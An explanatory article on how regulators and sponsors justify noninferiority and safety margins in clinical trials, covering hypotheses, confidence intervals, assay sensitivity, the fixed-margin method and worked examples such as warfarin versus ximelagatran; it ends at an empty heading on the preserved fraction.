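# Justifying noninferiority and safety margins in clinical trial regulation

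## How a noninferiority trial works

A noninferiority trial is meant to show that a new treatment is not worse than a comparator by more than a stated amount, called the margin. The comparator is usually an active control, meaning an established treatment for the same condition. Investigators randomly assign patients to one of the two treatments, measure the outcomes, and check whether the data rule out a shortfall as large as the margin. If they do, a regulator may accept the trial as evidence that the new drug works, even though no one in it took a placebo. The margin must be narrow enough to keep a useless drug from passing, but a very narrow one can require more patients than anyone could recruit. Developers and regulators of AI systems face the same difficulty of justifying a number when they set numeric limits on dangerous abilities.

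Most of the official guidance comes from three bodies. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency assess new drugs for their own markets, and the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH, now the International Council for Harmonisation) writes guidance for regulators in several regions. The ICH endorsed E10, its guidance on control groups, in July 2000, and the FDA published it as *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001). The ICH's statistical guidance, E9, is older. The fullest American account is the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), which followed a 2010 draft. In Europe, two papers from 2000 and 2005 cover the subject. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) would replace both, and consultation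 on it closed on 31 May 2026.

### Why finding no difference is not enough

The most direct way to learn whether a drug works is to compare it with a placebo, a dummy treatment that looks the same but contains no drug. Investigators begin with a null hypothesis, the claim they hope to reject. In this case, it is that patients respond no better to the test drug than to the placebo. If T is the response to the test drug and P is the response to the placebo, the null hypothesis is T − P ≤ 0. If the data lead them to reject it, the FDA considers the result interpretable with no assumption except a lack of bias.

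Under the ICH's E10 guideline, a placebo group is generally inappropriate when an available treatment prevents death or irreversible damage, with rare exceptions such as a standard therapy so toxic that many patients refuse it. Discomfort alone does not rule out a placebo, provided that patients join freely and know what they are giving up. E10 suggests that a short placebo trial in people with mildly raised blood pressure might be acceptable, but that a longer one, or one in sicker patients, probably would not be. Investigators can sometimes avoid the problem by giving every patient the standard drug and adding either the new drug or a placebo. However, that design tests whether the new drug adds anything to the standard one, so it is little help when the new drug is supposed to replace it.

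That leaves a direct comparison with the established drug. If such a trial finds no statistically significant difference (one too large to put down to chance), that does not show the two drugs are equally good, because the trial may have been too small to detect a difference. Suppose the established antibiotic cures 8 of 10 patients and the new one cures 5 of 10. The difference is not significant by the usual tests, but the data are consistent with the new drug's cure rate being anywhere from 10 percentage points higher to 70 points lower. A company that wanted to find no significant difference could make that result more likely by enrolling very few patients.

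A bigger trial cannot prove two drugs equal either. *Through the looking glass* (Schumi and Wittes, 2011), an introduction to the subject for investigators, explains that proving exact equivalence would take an infinite sample. Investigators therefore choose a shortfall they could accept and try to rule out any that is as large or larger. They have reason to accept some shortfall when the new drug has another benefit. Schumi and Wittes give the example of a tuberculosis drug with a simpler dosing schedule or fewer side effects.

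### The hypotheses and the test

Let C be the response to the active control, T the response to the new drug, and M the margin, with higher responses better. The hypotheses are then:

- H0: C − T ≥ M (the new drug is worse than the control by M or more)
- Ha: C − T < M (the new drug is worse by less than M, or is no worse at all)

In an ordinary trial, the investigators start from the assumption of "no difference" and try to reject it, but here they start from the assumption that the new drug is unacceptably bad, and anyone who claims otherwise must prove it. A small, uninformative trial therefore counts against the drug. M also helps determine the verdict, whereas in a superiority trial, as Schumi and Wittes note, the difference that investigators hope to see is used mainly to set the number of patients.

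The investigators calculate a two-sided 95% confidence interval for C − T, which is a range of plausible values for the true difference. If they repeated the trial endlessly, 95% of these intervals would contain the true difference. The new drug is noninferior if the upper bound of the interval is below M. The lower bound doesn't affect this conclusion. Some sources, including the European Medicines Agency, use an equivalent test in which they subtract the other way round, write the margin as −Δ, and require the whole interval for T − C to lie above −Δ.

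A type I error is the rejection of a true null hypothesis. In a noninferiority trial, it means passing a drug that is worse than the control by M or more. A 95% interval leaves a 2.5% risk of error at each end, so a drug whose true shortfall is exactly M has a 2.5% chance of passing, and a worse drug has a smaller chance. The FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) both use this figure. The EMA notes that the 2.5% applies to a given margin and does not measure the risk of wrongly inferring that the new drug would have beaten a placebo, an inference that also relies on older data.

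The table shows five hypothetical trials of a treatment for an infection, one for each possible outcome that Schumi and Wittes describe. The control cures 80% of patients, and the investigators have set the margin at 10 percentage points. Each confidence interval is the difference in cure rates plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is √[C(1 − C)/n + T(1 − T)/n], where C and T are the cure rates for the control and the new treatment, and n is the number of patients in each group.

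| Trial | Patients per group | Cured on control | Cured on new drug | C − T (points) | 95% interval | Verdict with M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 80% | 79% | 1 | −4.0 to 6.0 | Noninferior |
| 2 | 100 | 80% | 79% | 1 | −10.2 to 12.2 | Not shown noninferior |
| 3 | 2,000 | 80% | 76% | 4 | 1.4 to 6.6 | Noninferior, yet significantly worse |
| 4 | 500 | 80% | 86% | −6 | −10.6 to −1.4 | Noninferior and superior |
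| 5 | 500 | 80% | 70% | 10 | 4.7 to 15.3 | Not shown noninferior, and significantly worse |

Trials 1 and 2 have identical cure rates, and a conventional test would find no significant difference in either, but only trial 1 passes. Trial 2, with 100 patients per group, is too small to rule out a loss of 12 points. Its failure doesn't show that the drug is poor, only that there is too little evidence to establish noninferiority.

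The result of trial 3 surprises people. The new drug is worse than the control by any ordinary standard, because the whole interval lies above zero, but it is also noninferior, because the whole interval lies below 10. The FDA includes such a case among its illustrations. Both conclusions can hold because "noninferior" means only "not worse by as much as M", so a doctor who read the word without the value of M would be misled. Regulators can consider more than whether a trial passes. According to the European agency, a pass does not automatically lead to a favourable decision on benefits and risks, and the FDA also regards the estimated difference and the width of the interval as relevant.

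In trial 4 the investigators may also claim superiority, with no statistical penalty for the second test, because both conclusions come from the same interval. However, the European Medicines Agency strongly discourages choosing or changing the margin after the trial, because a company could hardly prove that the data had not influenced its decision. In trial 2, for example, someone who had seen the upper bound of 12.2 might look for clinical reasons to justify a margin of 13.

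Many trials count deaths or heart attacks instead of cures, and investigators then often compare the groups using a ratio. A risk ratio is the risk of an event in one group divided by the risk in the other. If 6% of patients die on the new drug and 5% on the control, the risk ratio is 1.2 and the risk difference is one percentage point. A hazard ratio is similar but takes account of time. It compares the groups' hazards, where the hazard is the rate at which an event occurs among people who have not yet had it. Either ratio is 1 when the groups are equal, so the margin is set above 1, at 1.25 for example, and the upper bound of the confidence interval must be below it.

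When a margin is set as a risk ratio, the number of extra deaths it permits depends on the death rate in the control group. A ratio of 1.25 corresponds to 1.25 extra deaths per hundred patients if 5% of the control group die, and 2.5 if 10% die. A margin that seemed strict when the investigators wrote the protocol can therefore permit twice as many extra deaths in a sicker population. The FDA cites, in favour of ratios, experience that they may be more stable than absolute differences when the background event rate varies between populations.

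### What a pass implies about the missing placebo

A comparison of two drugs yields C − T. A regulator who wants to know whether the new drug works at all needs T − P, and the trial has no placebo group. The way across is a piece of subtraction:

T − P = (C − P) − (C − T)

The trial supplies the last term, but C − P, the control's effect over placebo, has to come from elsewhere, normally from past trials that compared the control with a placebo. The new trial has no placebo group, so statisticians infer P, the result for a "putative placebo" group. The FDA uses M1 for the whole effect over placebo that the active control is assumed to have in the new trial. If the control actually has an effect of at least M1, and the trial rules out that T falls short of C by M1 or more, then T − P must be greater than zero.

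M1 is the largest margin that can support this conclusion. The FDA usually wants a smaller margin, M2, which is the largest clinically acceptable loss of the control's effect. M2 is set by medical judgement. It can never exceed M1, even if a larger difference might seem trivial to a clinician, because a drug that is worse than the control by more than M1 may have no effect.

Suppose that for the invented infection M1 is 20 points and M2 is 10. In trial 1 the upper bound is 6, so the new drug's cure rate is at least 14 points higher than a placebo's would have been. In trial 3 it is at least 13.4 points higher, so the drug is clearly useful even though it is worse than the control. In trial 2 the upper bound is 12.2, which lies between M2 and M1. The drug is therefore better than a placebo by at least 7.8 points, but it may have lost more of the control's benefit than doctors would accept.

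This reasoning holds only if the control had its 20-point effect in the new trial. The assumption that the control's effect is similar to its effect in past trials is called the constancy assumption. Suppose bacteria have grown resistant and the control now cures only 5 points more patients than a placebo. The investigators in trial 1 could not detect this from the difference between the groups, because the upper bound would still be 6, which is below the margin. But a drug 6 points worse than the control would now cure fewer patients than a placebo.

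### Assay sensitivity

The FDA has had a rule about this weakness since 23 May 1985, when its *New drug and antibiotic regulations* took effect. The rule is in 21 CFR 314.126, *Adequate and well-controlled studies* (2010 edition). The FDA wrote there that when a company sets out to show that its drug is similar to an active control, similarity can mean "either that both drugs were effective or that neither was effective". The company's report should therefore assess whether the study could have detected a difference and explain why the drugs should be considered effective in that study, for example by citing earlier placebo-controlled trials of the control. The wording was the same in a copy on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal rules, which was last checked for updates in August 2026.

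A noninferiority trial can pass a drug that does not work. Suppose investigators give a new antidepressant to 500 patients and an established one to another 500, and half of each group recover. The difference in recovery rates is zero, with a confidence interval from −6.2 to 6.2 percentage points, so the new drug easily passes with a margin of 10 points. But if half the patients would also have recovered on a placebo, neither drug had any effect in this trial, and a placebo tested in place of the new drug would probably have passed too. Enrolling more patients would narrow the interval around zero and make the false pass more likely.

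Such a trial lacks assay sensitivity, the ability to detect a difference of a specified size between treatments if there is one. E10 defines it as the ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one, without specifying a size. The FDA's later definition is stricter, requiring that the control would have beaten placebo by at least M1 if the trial had included a placebo group. The FDA's definition is better for setting a margin. If the control has only a quarter of its expected effect, a large enough trial can still tell a good drug from a useless one, and so meet E10's definition, but the margin would be far too wide.

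A superiority trial that finds one treatment better than the other has shown that it had assay sensitivity. If it lacks assay sensitivity, it fails, which may leave a good drug unrecognised but does not bring a useless one to market. A noninferiority trial that lacks assay sensitivity, however, tends to succeed. Because a successful result does not show whether the trial had assay sensitivity, the investigators must use outside evidence to argue that it did. To that extent, as the FDA acknowledges, the design resembles a comparison with historical patients rather than a self-contained experiment.

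The strength of the outside evidence depends heavily on the disease. For many infections, cure rates on effective drugs far exceed the rate at which patients recover unaided, so few people would doubt that a standard antibiotic was working. But the ICH's working group listed depression, anxiety, dementia, angina and seasonal allergies among the conditions where drugs accepted as effective regularly fail to beat a placebo in well-run trials, because many patients improve anyway or because the drug's effect is small or variable. The evidence in heart disease is also less consistent than one might expect. The largest placebo-controlled trial of aspirin after a heart attack did not show an effect, according to the FDA, although the other trials all favoured aspirin, and of more than 30 trials of beta blockers after a heart attack, only a small number showed a significant benefit. If any of the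 unsuccessful trials had been a noninferiority trial with aspirin or a beta blocker as the control, an inert drug might well have passed.

The FDA accepts three kinds of support for assay sensitivity: a record of past trials in which the control reliably beat a placebo, close similarity between those trials and the new one, and good conduct of the new trial. Conduct matters because a poorly run trial makes treatments look alike. Schumi and Wittes give the extreme example of a trial with randomisation so botched that each group contains an equal mix of patients on either drug. Such a trial would very probably find noninferiority. Investigators can also look for warning signs in the control group, such as a cure rate far from the usual one. All of this evidence is indirect, and no amount of it measures the control's effect in the new trial.

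A three-arm trial tests assay sensitivity directly. Investigators randomise patients to the new drug, the active control or a placebo, then compare the control with the placebo. However, the placebo group raises the same ethical objection that led them to consider a noninferiority trial. The European Medicines Agency says the design may be suitable where a disease is transient or progresses slowly and a limited time on placebo does patients no lasting harm. Where assay sensitivity is already in doubt, the agency advises against a noninferiority trial without a placebo group. If a placebo group is impossible in such a case, the company may have to show that its drug is better than the control.

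### Three aims that need different margins

People use "noninferiority" to describe three aims, and a margin that suits one may be useless for another. The European draft explains these aims most clearly.

The most common aim is to show that the new drug has an effect over placebo, which the European Medicines Agency calls absolute efficacy. The active control stands in for a placebo, which would be unethical to use, and the margin must not exceed M1. A drug can achieve this aim while being much less effective than the control. The FDA warns that it uses "non-inferior" in a special sense, to mean that a drug has been shown to work, not that it has been shown to be as effective as the control or even nearly so.

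A regulator may instead want to know that patients who switch from the control to the new drug lose no more than an acceptable part of their benefit. The trial's purpose is then to compare the new drug with the control, and the margin is M2. The European agency expects this evidence when patients must keep a defined amount of the control's efficacy to avoid serious, long-term or irreversible harm. One trial can have both aims. Trial 2, with its upper bound of 12.2, would achieve the first but not the second.

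The remaining aim is to rule out harm. A company may need to show that its drug does not raise the risk of heart attacks, for example, by an unacceptable amount compared with another drug, a placebo or no treatment. The trial must rule out an increase as large as a set amount, called the risk margin. If 2% of the comparison group have a heart attack and the risk margin is one percentage point, the upper bound of the confidence interval for the increase must be below one point. The calculation is the same as for efficacy, but the margin needs a different justification. An efficacy margin cannot exceed M1, because past trials indicate how much effect there is to lose. Past trials cannot establish how many extra heart attacks are acceptable, so the European agency asks for a clinical justification. The FDA's 2016 guidance expressly excludes safety.

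Assay sensitivity also matters when a trial tests for harm, even if the trial has a placebo group. If equal numbers of patients on the drug and on placebo have heart attacks, the drug may be safe, or the trial may have been unable to detect the harm, for instance because patients took too little of the drug or stayed in the trial too briefly. ICH E10 recommends that such a trial ordinarily include another group on a treatment known to cause the harm, so that investigators can check that the trial is able to detect it.

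## The case for basing the margin on the control drug's past effect

If the margin is wider than the control drug's real effect, a drug that works no better than placebo can pass. This is the main reason for calculating the margin from past trials. It is also the basis for the rule in the ICH's E10 guidance that the margin cannot exceed the smallest effect over placebo that investigators can reliably expect the control to have in the planned trial.

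Suppose the control cures 80% of patients and a placebo would cure 70%, so the control's effect is 10 percentage points. Suppose also that the new drug is inert, so it too cures 70%. If the investigators enrol 2,000 patients per group, they will probably find that its cure rate is about 10 points below the control's, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 7.3 to 12.7. Whether the drug passes then depends almost entirely on the margin. The table shows its chance of passing for three margins and two trial sizes.

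| Margin (points) | Inert drug passes, 2,000 patients per group | Inert drug passes, 8,000 patients per group |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| 12 | 31% | 84% |
| 10 | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Only the margin of 10 points keeps the error rate at the 2.5% that regulators intend.

The FDA acknowledges "a powerful tendency to be conservative" about margins, because a margin that is too wide may lead seriously ill patients to take an ineffective drug in place of one that works. A margin that is too narrow may cause a good drug to fail, which is a less serious mistake.

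The ICH did not explain how to calculate the margin. It noted in E10 that there was little published experience of doing so. The FDA set out a procedure in its 2016 guidance, and the European Medicines Agency describes much the same one in its 2025 draft. This is the fixed-margin method, which has four steps:

1. Find the relevant trials that compared the control with a placebo.
2. Pool their results into one estimate of the control's effect, with a 95% confidence interval.
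3. Take the end of that interval nearest to no effect as M1.
4. Run the new trial and check whether its own 95% confidence interval excludes a loss as large as the margin, which is M1 or, more often, the smaller M2.

Statisticians also call this the 95%-95% method, after its two confidence intervals.

### Finding the past trials

The European Medicines Agency expects a company to review the literature systematically before it plans the trial, and to record the selected studies in the protocol. The company must also explain its selection criteria and discuss publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish favourable results more often than unfavourable ones. *Derivation of the non-inferiority margin for the evaluation of direct oral anticoagulants* (Prins and Lensing, 2013) reports such a review for drugs that treat blood clots in the veins. The review included only randomised trials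 that used objective tests both to diagnose the original clot and to confirm any recurrence.

They also accepted trials whose comparison group received no treatment or a less intensive one. This is consistent with E10, where the relevant quantity is the control's superiority over its comparator in past trials. Patients' improvement after starting the drug is no substitute for this comparison, because some would have improved anyway. If the control has beaten another active drug, the FDA treats the difference as a conservative estimate of the control's effect, since the other drug may also have had some effect.

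The FDA wants the control drug's effect estimated from all available controlled trials, including those done after the drug went on sale, unless a trial has a significant defect. The effect size on the drug's label is not enough because, according to the FDA, it usually comes from the trials that supported approval, and the agency may never have analysed the ones that failed. The agency may also pool trials of closely related drugs. If their effects differ considerably, it suggests estimating the average effect and using the drug with the largest effect as the control in the new trial.

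Leaving out failed trials exaggerates the control's effect and makes M1 too large. The FDA's example is aspirin given after a heart attack to prevent death. Five placebo-controlled trials published between 1974 and 1980 found risk ratios between 0.70 and 0.83. The sixth and largest, the Aspirin Myocardial Infarction Study (AMIS), found 1.12, with death rates of 10.9% on aspirin and 9.7% on placebo. A simple weighted average of all six gives a risk ratio of 0.91, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.82 to 1.02. The interval includes 1, so these trials can't be used to set an M1.

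Without AMIS, the largest of the six trials, the same weighted average is 0.79, with an interval from 0.68 to 0.91. The FDA does not report this result, but it can be calculated from the published intervals. A company that left out AMIS could claim an M1 of about 1.09, the inverse of 0.91, and run a noninferiority trial against a drug that had not been shown to prevent these deaths.

There can be good reasons to exclude a trial, but an unwelcome result is not one of them. The FDA left out a seventh aspirin trial, ISIS-2, because its investigators gave the drug during the first day after the heart attack and so addressed a different question. The European Medicines Agency adds that very strict inclusion criteria leave few trials to pool and may themselves introduce bias.

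### Pooling the results

Pooling gives more weight to more precise trials. If y is the effect found in a trial and SE is its standard error, the pooled estimate is

pooled effect = Σ(w × y) / Σw, where w = 1/(SE² + τ²)

and its standard error is 1/√Σw. For risk ratios, y is the logarithm of the ratio, so that a halving and a doubling of risk are equally far from zero. The remaining term, τ², is the variance of the true effect from one trial to another.

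A fixed-effect analysis, which is unrelated to the fixed-margin method, sets τ² to zero. This assumes that every trial estimated the same true effect and that the results differ only by chance. A random-effects analysis estimates τ² from the spread of the results. The FDA recommends random-effects methods for checking whether the results vary more than chance would explain. If they do, the analysis must account for the extra variation, which generally makes the margin more conservative.

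For the aspirin trials, the random-effects estimate is 0.86, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.08. This is more favourable to aspirin than the fixed-effect estimate of 0.91, because adding τ² makes the weights more equal and reduces AMIS's share from about 41% to about 26%. But the interval is also wider, and M1 depends on its upper end. The FDA considered even this analysis doubtful, because the AMIS result differed significantly from the average of the other trials.

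### From the interval to M1

The European Medicines Agency gives an example in which the control's benefit over placebo has a 95% confidence interval from 10 to 16 points. The largest permissible margin is 10 rather than the midpoint, 13, because 13 is only the best single estimate and the true effect could easily be lower. The FDA likewise warns against presuming that a new trial will repeat the pooled estimate, let alone the largest effect seen in any one trial.

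Let D be the pooled estimate of the control's effect and SE<sub>H</sub> its standard error. Then M1 = D − 1.96 × SE<sub>H</sub>. In the new trial, let L be the observed shortfall of the new drug and SE<sub>N</sub> its standard error. The drug passes if L + 1.96 × SE<sub>N</sub> is less than M1, which rearranges to

(D − L) − 1.96 × (SE<sub>H</sub> + SE<sub>N</sub>) > 0

The first term, D − L, estimates the new drug's effect over the putative placebo. The drug passes only if this estimate is large enough to outweigh the uncertainty from both sets of data. Adding the two standard errors overstates that uncertainty, because independent errors partly cancel. The FDA regards the excess as an allowance for small departures from constancy. The main alternative, the synthesis method, does not include this allowance.

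One might object that M1 should come from a prediction interval, which is much wider than a confidence interval. A confidence interval is meant to contain the true effect, while a prediction interval is meant to contain the result another trial would observe, which also depends on which patients happen to enrol. In the European example, if a further placebo-controlled trial had a standard error of 2 points, the prediction interval for its result would run from about 8 to 18 points. The FDA suggested in its 2010 draft that the lower confidence bound limited the effect the control would have in the new trial, but corrected this in 2016.

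It nevertheless kept the confidence interval. The past trials bound the control's true effect over placebo, and the new trial bounds the true difference between the two drugs. The new trial's interval already allows for chance in that trial, so a prediction interval would count the same uncertainty twice. This reasoning holds if the control's true effect is the same in every trial. If the effect varies, investigators can know its average very precisely and still overestimate it in the new trial.

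The FDA used the fixed-margin method to evaluate reteplase, which dissolves the clots that cause heart attacks. Pooled trials of an older drug, streptokinase, showed that it lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points compared with placebo. The lower confidence bound on that effect was 2.1 points, which became M1. The FDA decided that reteplase could lose no more than half of M1, so the new trial, INJECT, had to rule out a death rate 1.05 points higher than with streptokinase. It did, and the FDA approved the drug. INJECT used a one-sided 95% confidence interval, which allows a 5% risk of error instead of the usual 2.5%.

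### Warfarin and ximelagatran

The FDA's fullest example is the SPORTIF V trial. Its investigators compared ximelagatran, then a new anticoagulant, with warfarin in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots and strokes. Warfarin greatly reduces the risk of stroke in these patients, so a placebo group would have been hard to defend. Six placebo-controlled trials of warfarin, published between 1989 and 1993, provided the evidence for M1.

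| Trial | Events / patient-years, placebo | Events / patient-years, warfarin | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFASAK | 21/398 (5.28%) | 9/413 (2.18%) | 0.41 (0.19–0.89) |
| BAATAF | 13/435 (2.99%) | 3/487 (0.62%) | 0.21 (0.06–0.72) |
| EAFT | 54/405 (13.3%) | 21/507 (4.14%) | 0.31 (0.19–0.51) |
| CAFA | 11/241 (4.56%) | 7/237 (2.95%) | 0.65 (0.26–1.64) |
| SPAF I | 20/244 (8.20%) | 8/260 (3.08%) | 0.38 (0.17–0.84) |
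| SPINAF | 24/483 (4.97%) | 9/489 (1.84%) | 0.37 (0.17–0.79) |

The events are strokes and clots that lodged elsewhere in the body. Warfarin did better than placebo in all six trials, significantly in five. The exception, CAFA, stopped early because the AFASAK and SPAF I results were so favourable. Stopping a trial because its own results look good can exaggerate the drug's effect, but the FDA saw no sign of that here and kept CAFA in the analysis.

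The agency was also concerned that patients and doctors in four of the trials knew who was taking warfarin, which could have influenced judgements about whether an event had occurred. Another concern was that EAFT enrolled only people who had recently had a stroke or a brief stroke-like attack, and its placebo group had events at a rate of 13.3% a year, compared with 3.0% to 8.2% in the other trials. But EAFT's risk ratio was similar to most of the others, which the FDA found relatively reassuring because it suggested that warfarin reduces risk by about the same proportion in high-risk and lower-risk patients.

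A random-effects analysis gave a pooled risk ratio of 0.361 for warfarin compared with placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.248 to 0.527. The end of the interval nearest to no effect, 0.527, is a 47% reduction in risk. Because the new trial compares ximelagatran with warfarin, the FDA inverted this ratio to get the risk on placebo relative to warfarin, and set M1 at 1/0.527 = 1.898. At that bound, patients taking a new drug that had no effect would have about 1.9 times the risk of patients taking warfarin.

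The FDA required ximelagatran to keep half of warfarin's effect, measured on the logarithmic scale. Halving a number's logarithm is the same as taking the number's square root, so the margin M2 = √1.898 = 1.378.

In SPORTIF V, the risk ratio for ximelagatran compared with warfarin was 1.39 (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 2.12). The upper bound is above M2, so the trial did not show that ximelagatran is noninferior. It is also above M1, so by this method the trial did not even show that ximelagatran works.

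Ximelagatran may still have worked. Multiplying the two estimates, 1.39 × 0.361, gives a risk ratio of about 0.50 compared with the putative placebo, so the best guess is that the drug halved the risk. But multiplying the two unfavourable bounds, 2.12 × 0.527, gives 1.12, or 12% more risk than with a placebo. The fixed-margin method requires the drug to pass on the unfavourable figures, so a regulator who uses it accepts that it will sometimes reject a drug that probably works.

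The calculation of M1 also involves choices that the final figure doesn't show. The FDA puts the standard error of the pooled warfarin estimate at 0.154 on the logarithmic scale. If the interval extended the usual 1.96 standard errors on each side, its upper bound would be 0.488 and M1 would be 2.05. The published interval extends about 2.45 standard errors. The FDA does not explain why, although statisticians often use a larger multiplier when they have only a few trials. Including EAFT matters more. It has about 38% of the weight, and without it, using the ordinary multiplier, M1 would fall from 2.05 to about 1.7. The FDA had reasons for including EAFT, but someone more concerned about the difference in patients could defend a noticeably stricter margin. In this case none of these choices affects the verdict, because 2.12 is above all of these margins.

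The patients in SPORTIF V also differed from those in the older trials. For example, 81% had a history of high blood pressure, compared with 32% to 55% in the earlier trials, and 41% were over 65 with coronary artery disease, compared with 7% to 17%. The confidence interval cannot show whether such differences change warfarin's effect.

Some published accounts of the trial reach the opposite conclusion. The review *Newer Anticoagulants for Non-Valvular Atrial Fibrillation* reports that ximelagatran was noninferior to warfarin in both SPORTIF V and its companion trial, SPORTIF III. Another review, *Stroke Prevention in Atrial Fibrillation*, gives the SPORTIF V event rates as 1.6% a year on ximelagatran and 1.2% on warfarin. The difference of 0.4 percentage points a year looks small, and the trial could meet a margin expressed in percentage points but fail one expressed as a ratio.

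Suppose investigators allowed a difference of two percentage points a year. With an event rate of 1.2% on warfarin, that margin would permit a rate of up to 3.2% on the new drug. But on the FDA's conservative estimate, the rate on a placebo would have been only 1.2% × 1.898, or about 2.3% a year, so a drug that did nothing could pass. To stay within M1, the margin could be no more than about 1.1 points. Ximelagatran never reached the American market, which the first of the two reviews attributes to concerns about liver damage.

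An M1 of 1.9 is not a strict standard, even though SPORTIF V failed to exclude it. *Transitioning to active-controlled trials to evaluate cardiovascular safety and efficacy of medications*, an article about trials of diabetes drugs, uses the same example to show how wide the margin becomes when the control is very effective. In a trial large enough to have a standard error of 0.1, a new anticoagulant could cause 50% more strokes than warfarin and still pass, because the upper confidence bound would be 1.82. The drug would clearly be better than a placebo, but few doctors would want to prescribe it in place of warfarin. Excluding M1 can therefore keep a useless drug from passing, but limiting how much worse than the control a drug may be requires other reasoning.

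### When there is only one past trial

When a drug prevents deaths or strokes, regulators often approve it after a single trial, so a company may have only one result from which to derive M1. One trial gives no information about how much the effect varies between trials. Its confidence interval reflects only the chance variation from sampling its own patients.

The FDA suggests that a cautious company could use a wider interval, such as a 99% confidence interval. If EAFT had been the only warfarin trial, the 95% interval would have given an M1 of 1.96, and the 99% interval about 1.7. If SPINAF had been the only one, the 95% interval would have given 1.27, but the 99% interval would have reached 1 and left no margin, even though the trial succeeded and warfarin cut the risk by 63%. The FDA acknowledges that the wider interval is practical only when the control's effect is very large, and that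 even then the new trial often has to be enormous.

Other evidence may justify using the 95% interval even when the control has only one past trial. The FDA mentions similar results for closely related drugs, similar results for the control in related diseases, and consistent effects across subgroups of the trial, such as men and women. The agency also usually expects more than one noninferiority trial of the new drug when M1 rests on a single past study. None of this measures the variation between trials, but it makes a chance result less likely.

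### Drugs with no usable M1

For some effective drugs, no calculation yields a usable margin, sometimes because the effect is too small. When the FDA assessed aspirin for preventing death or another heart attack, it found a pooled risk ratio of about 0.8, with an upper bound of about 1.0. The resulting M1 is so close to no difference that a trial would need an unrealistic number of patients. The FDA was also troubled that the largest and most recent trial, AMIS, showed no significant effect. The European Medicines Agency calls it bad practice to choose a margin in such cases based on the trial a company can afford. It says the company should instead acknowledge that it cannot demonstrate efficacy to the expected standard.

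Effective drugs for depression and pain so often fail to beat a placebo that nobody can specify trial conditions in which they reliably have even a minimum effect. The FDA adds insomnia, pain and the symptoms of irritable bowel disease to the ICH's list of conditions with this problem.

A noninferiority trial depends on the control's effect in that particular trial, so pooling many past trials does not solve this problem, even if it gives a correct confidence interval for the average effect. Suppose a painkiller lowers pain scores by 4 points in half of all trials and has no effect in the other half. With enough trials, investigators would find an average effect of 2 points, with an interval of perhaps 1.6 to 2.4, and the fixed-margin method would give an M1 of 1.6. But the control would have no effect in half of all new trials. In those trials, an inert drug would perform just as well as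 the control and would be judged noninferior if the trial were large.

The ICH's E10 guideline advises against a noninferiority design if similar placebo-controlled trials "more than occasionally" fail to distinguish the control from placebo and nothing about those trials explains the failures. In that case, investigators can interpret only a finding that the new drug is superior. The ICH put no number on "more than occasionally" and conceded that the decision is partly a matter of judgement. The FDA accepted one nonsignificant result among six trials of warfarin. None of the six trials of aspirin's effect on death was significant on its own.

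In many conditions with no M1, a placebo group is ethically acceptable, at least for a short time. The rule is harder to apply after a heart attack, when it may be wrong to withhold aspirin and impossible to use it as the control in a noninferiority trial. For such cases, the FDA lists other designs that aim to show superiority. Investigators can add the new drug to existing treatment, study patients who cannot tolerate the established drug or have not responded to it, or compare several doses of the new drug.

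### When untreated patients can stand in for a placebo group

Some drugs, such as antibiotics for pneumonia (the FDA's example), came into use before placebo-controlled trials were common, and their effects were so large that no one later thought it right to withhold them. No placebo trials exist from which to calculate M1, only records of how patients fared without specific treatment.

The FDA accepts such records when there is a good estimate of how untreated patients fare, an estimate of the control's cure rate (preferably from several settings), and reason to think that the treated and untreated patients were comparable. The two rates must also be far apart. If 10% to 20% of patients recover untreated and 70% to 80% recover on the drug, the gap is large enough to support a margin. If the rates are 40% and 55%, the FDA would not accept a margin of 15 points, because a change in how doctors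 define the disease or in the other care they give could easily account for the whole difference. Clinical impressions do not count as evidence of either rate. In E10, the ICH likewise describes comparisons based on general medical knowledge as "particularly treacherous".

For deaths from pneumonia, the FDA relied on three studies published between 1943 and 1964.

| Published | Deaths, untreated | Deaths, treated | Difference in points (95% interval) |
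|---|---|---|---|
| 1943 | 41% of 2,832 | 17% of 1,220 (sulfonamides) | 24 (21–27) |
| 1951 | 30.5% of 1,087 | 12.3% of 1,274 (sulfonamides) | 18.2 (15–21) |
| 1951 | 30.5% of 1,087 | 5.1% of 920 (penicillins and tetracyclines) | 25.4 (22–28) |
| 1964 | 82% of 17 | 17% of 437 | 65 (41–79) |

The studies behind these figures did not randomise patients to treatment, and many of the untreated patients in the first two studies fell ill years before some of the treated ones. The 82% comes from only 17 people, all with bacteria in their blood. Hospital care has since improved, and doctors now recognise pneumonia caused by many bacteria that the early studies did not cover. The FDA concluded that the fixed-margin method could not produce an M1 from such data.

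The FDA nevertheless accepted a margin of about 10 percentage points for deaths. The lowest bound in the table is 15 points, so a margin of 10 would exceed the real effect only if that effect were more than a third smaller than the bound. This argument is much looser than the one for warfarin, because no formula leads from 15 to 10. The FDA justified the figure partly by arguing that an antibiotic that met it would clearly be better than no treatment, and partly by clinical judgement about how great a risk of additional deaths to allow with a new antibiotic.

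## The case for basing the margin on clinically acceptable loss

The FDA's margin for pneumonia depended partly on a judgement about how many extra deaths to risk with a new antibiotic. The ICH's statistical guidance, E9, defines the margin by the same kind of judgement, as "the largest difference that can be judged as being clinically acceptable" (section 3.3.2, Federal Register, 1998). Under E9, companies should justify their choice on clinical grounds, and the margin should be smaller than the differences seen when the control was tested for superiority. Past trials therefore set an upper limit, but the number comes from medical judgement. This limit is looser than M1 because it uses the differences observed in past trials rather than the lower confidence bound.

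The FDA argues that if a control is too important for investigators to give patients a placebo instead, it would usually also be unethical to accept a new drug that loses most of the control's benefit. For example, the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase prevents at least 210 deaths for every 10,000 people treated for a heart attack. A new drug that prevented 10 deaths per 10,000 would be better than a placebo, and a large enough trial with a margin of M1 could show this. But if doctors used it in place of streptokinase, about 200 more people in every 10,000 would die.

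The argument is strongest when patients take the new drug instead of the old one, because they then give up the old drug's protection. Some critics object that American law requires only proof that a drug works, but they are disputing the FDA's authority to require more rather than the medical argument.

### The preserved fraction

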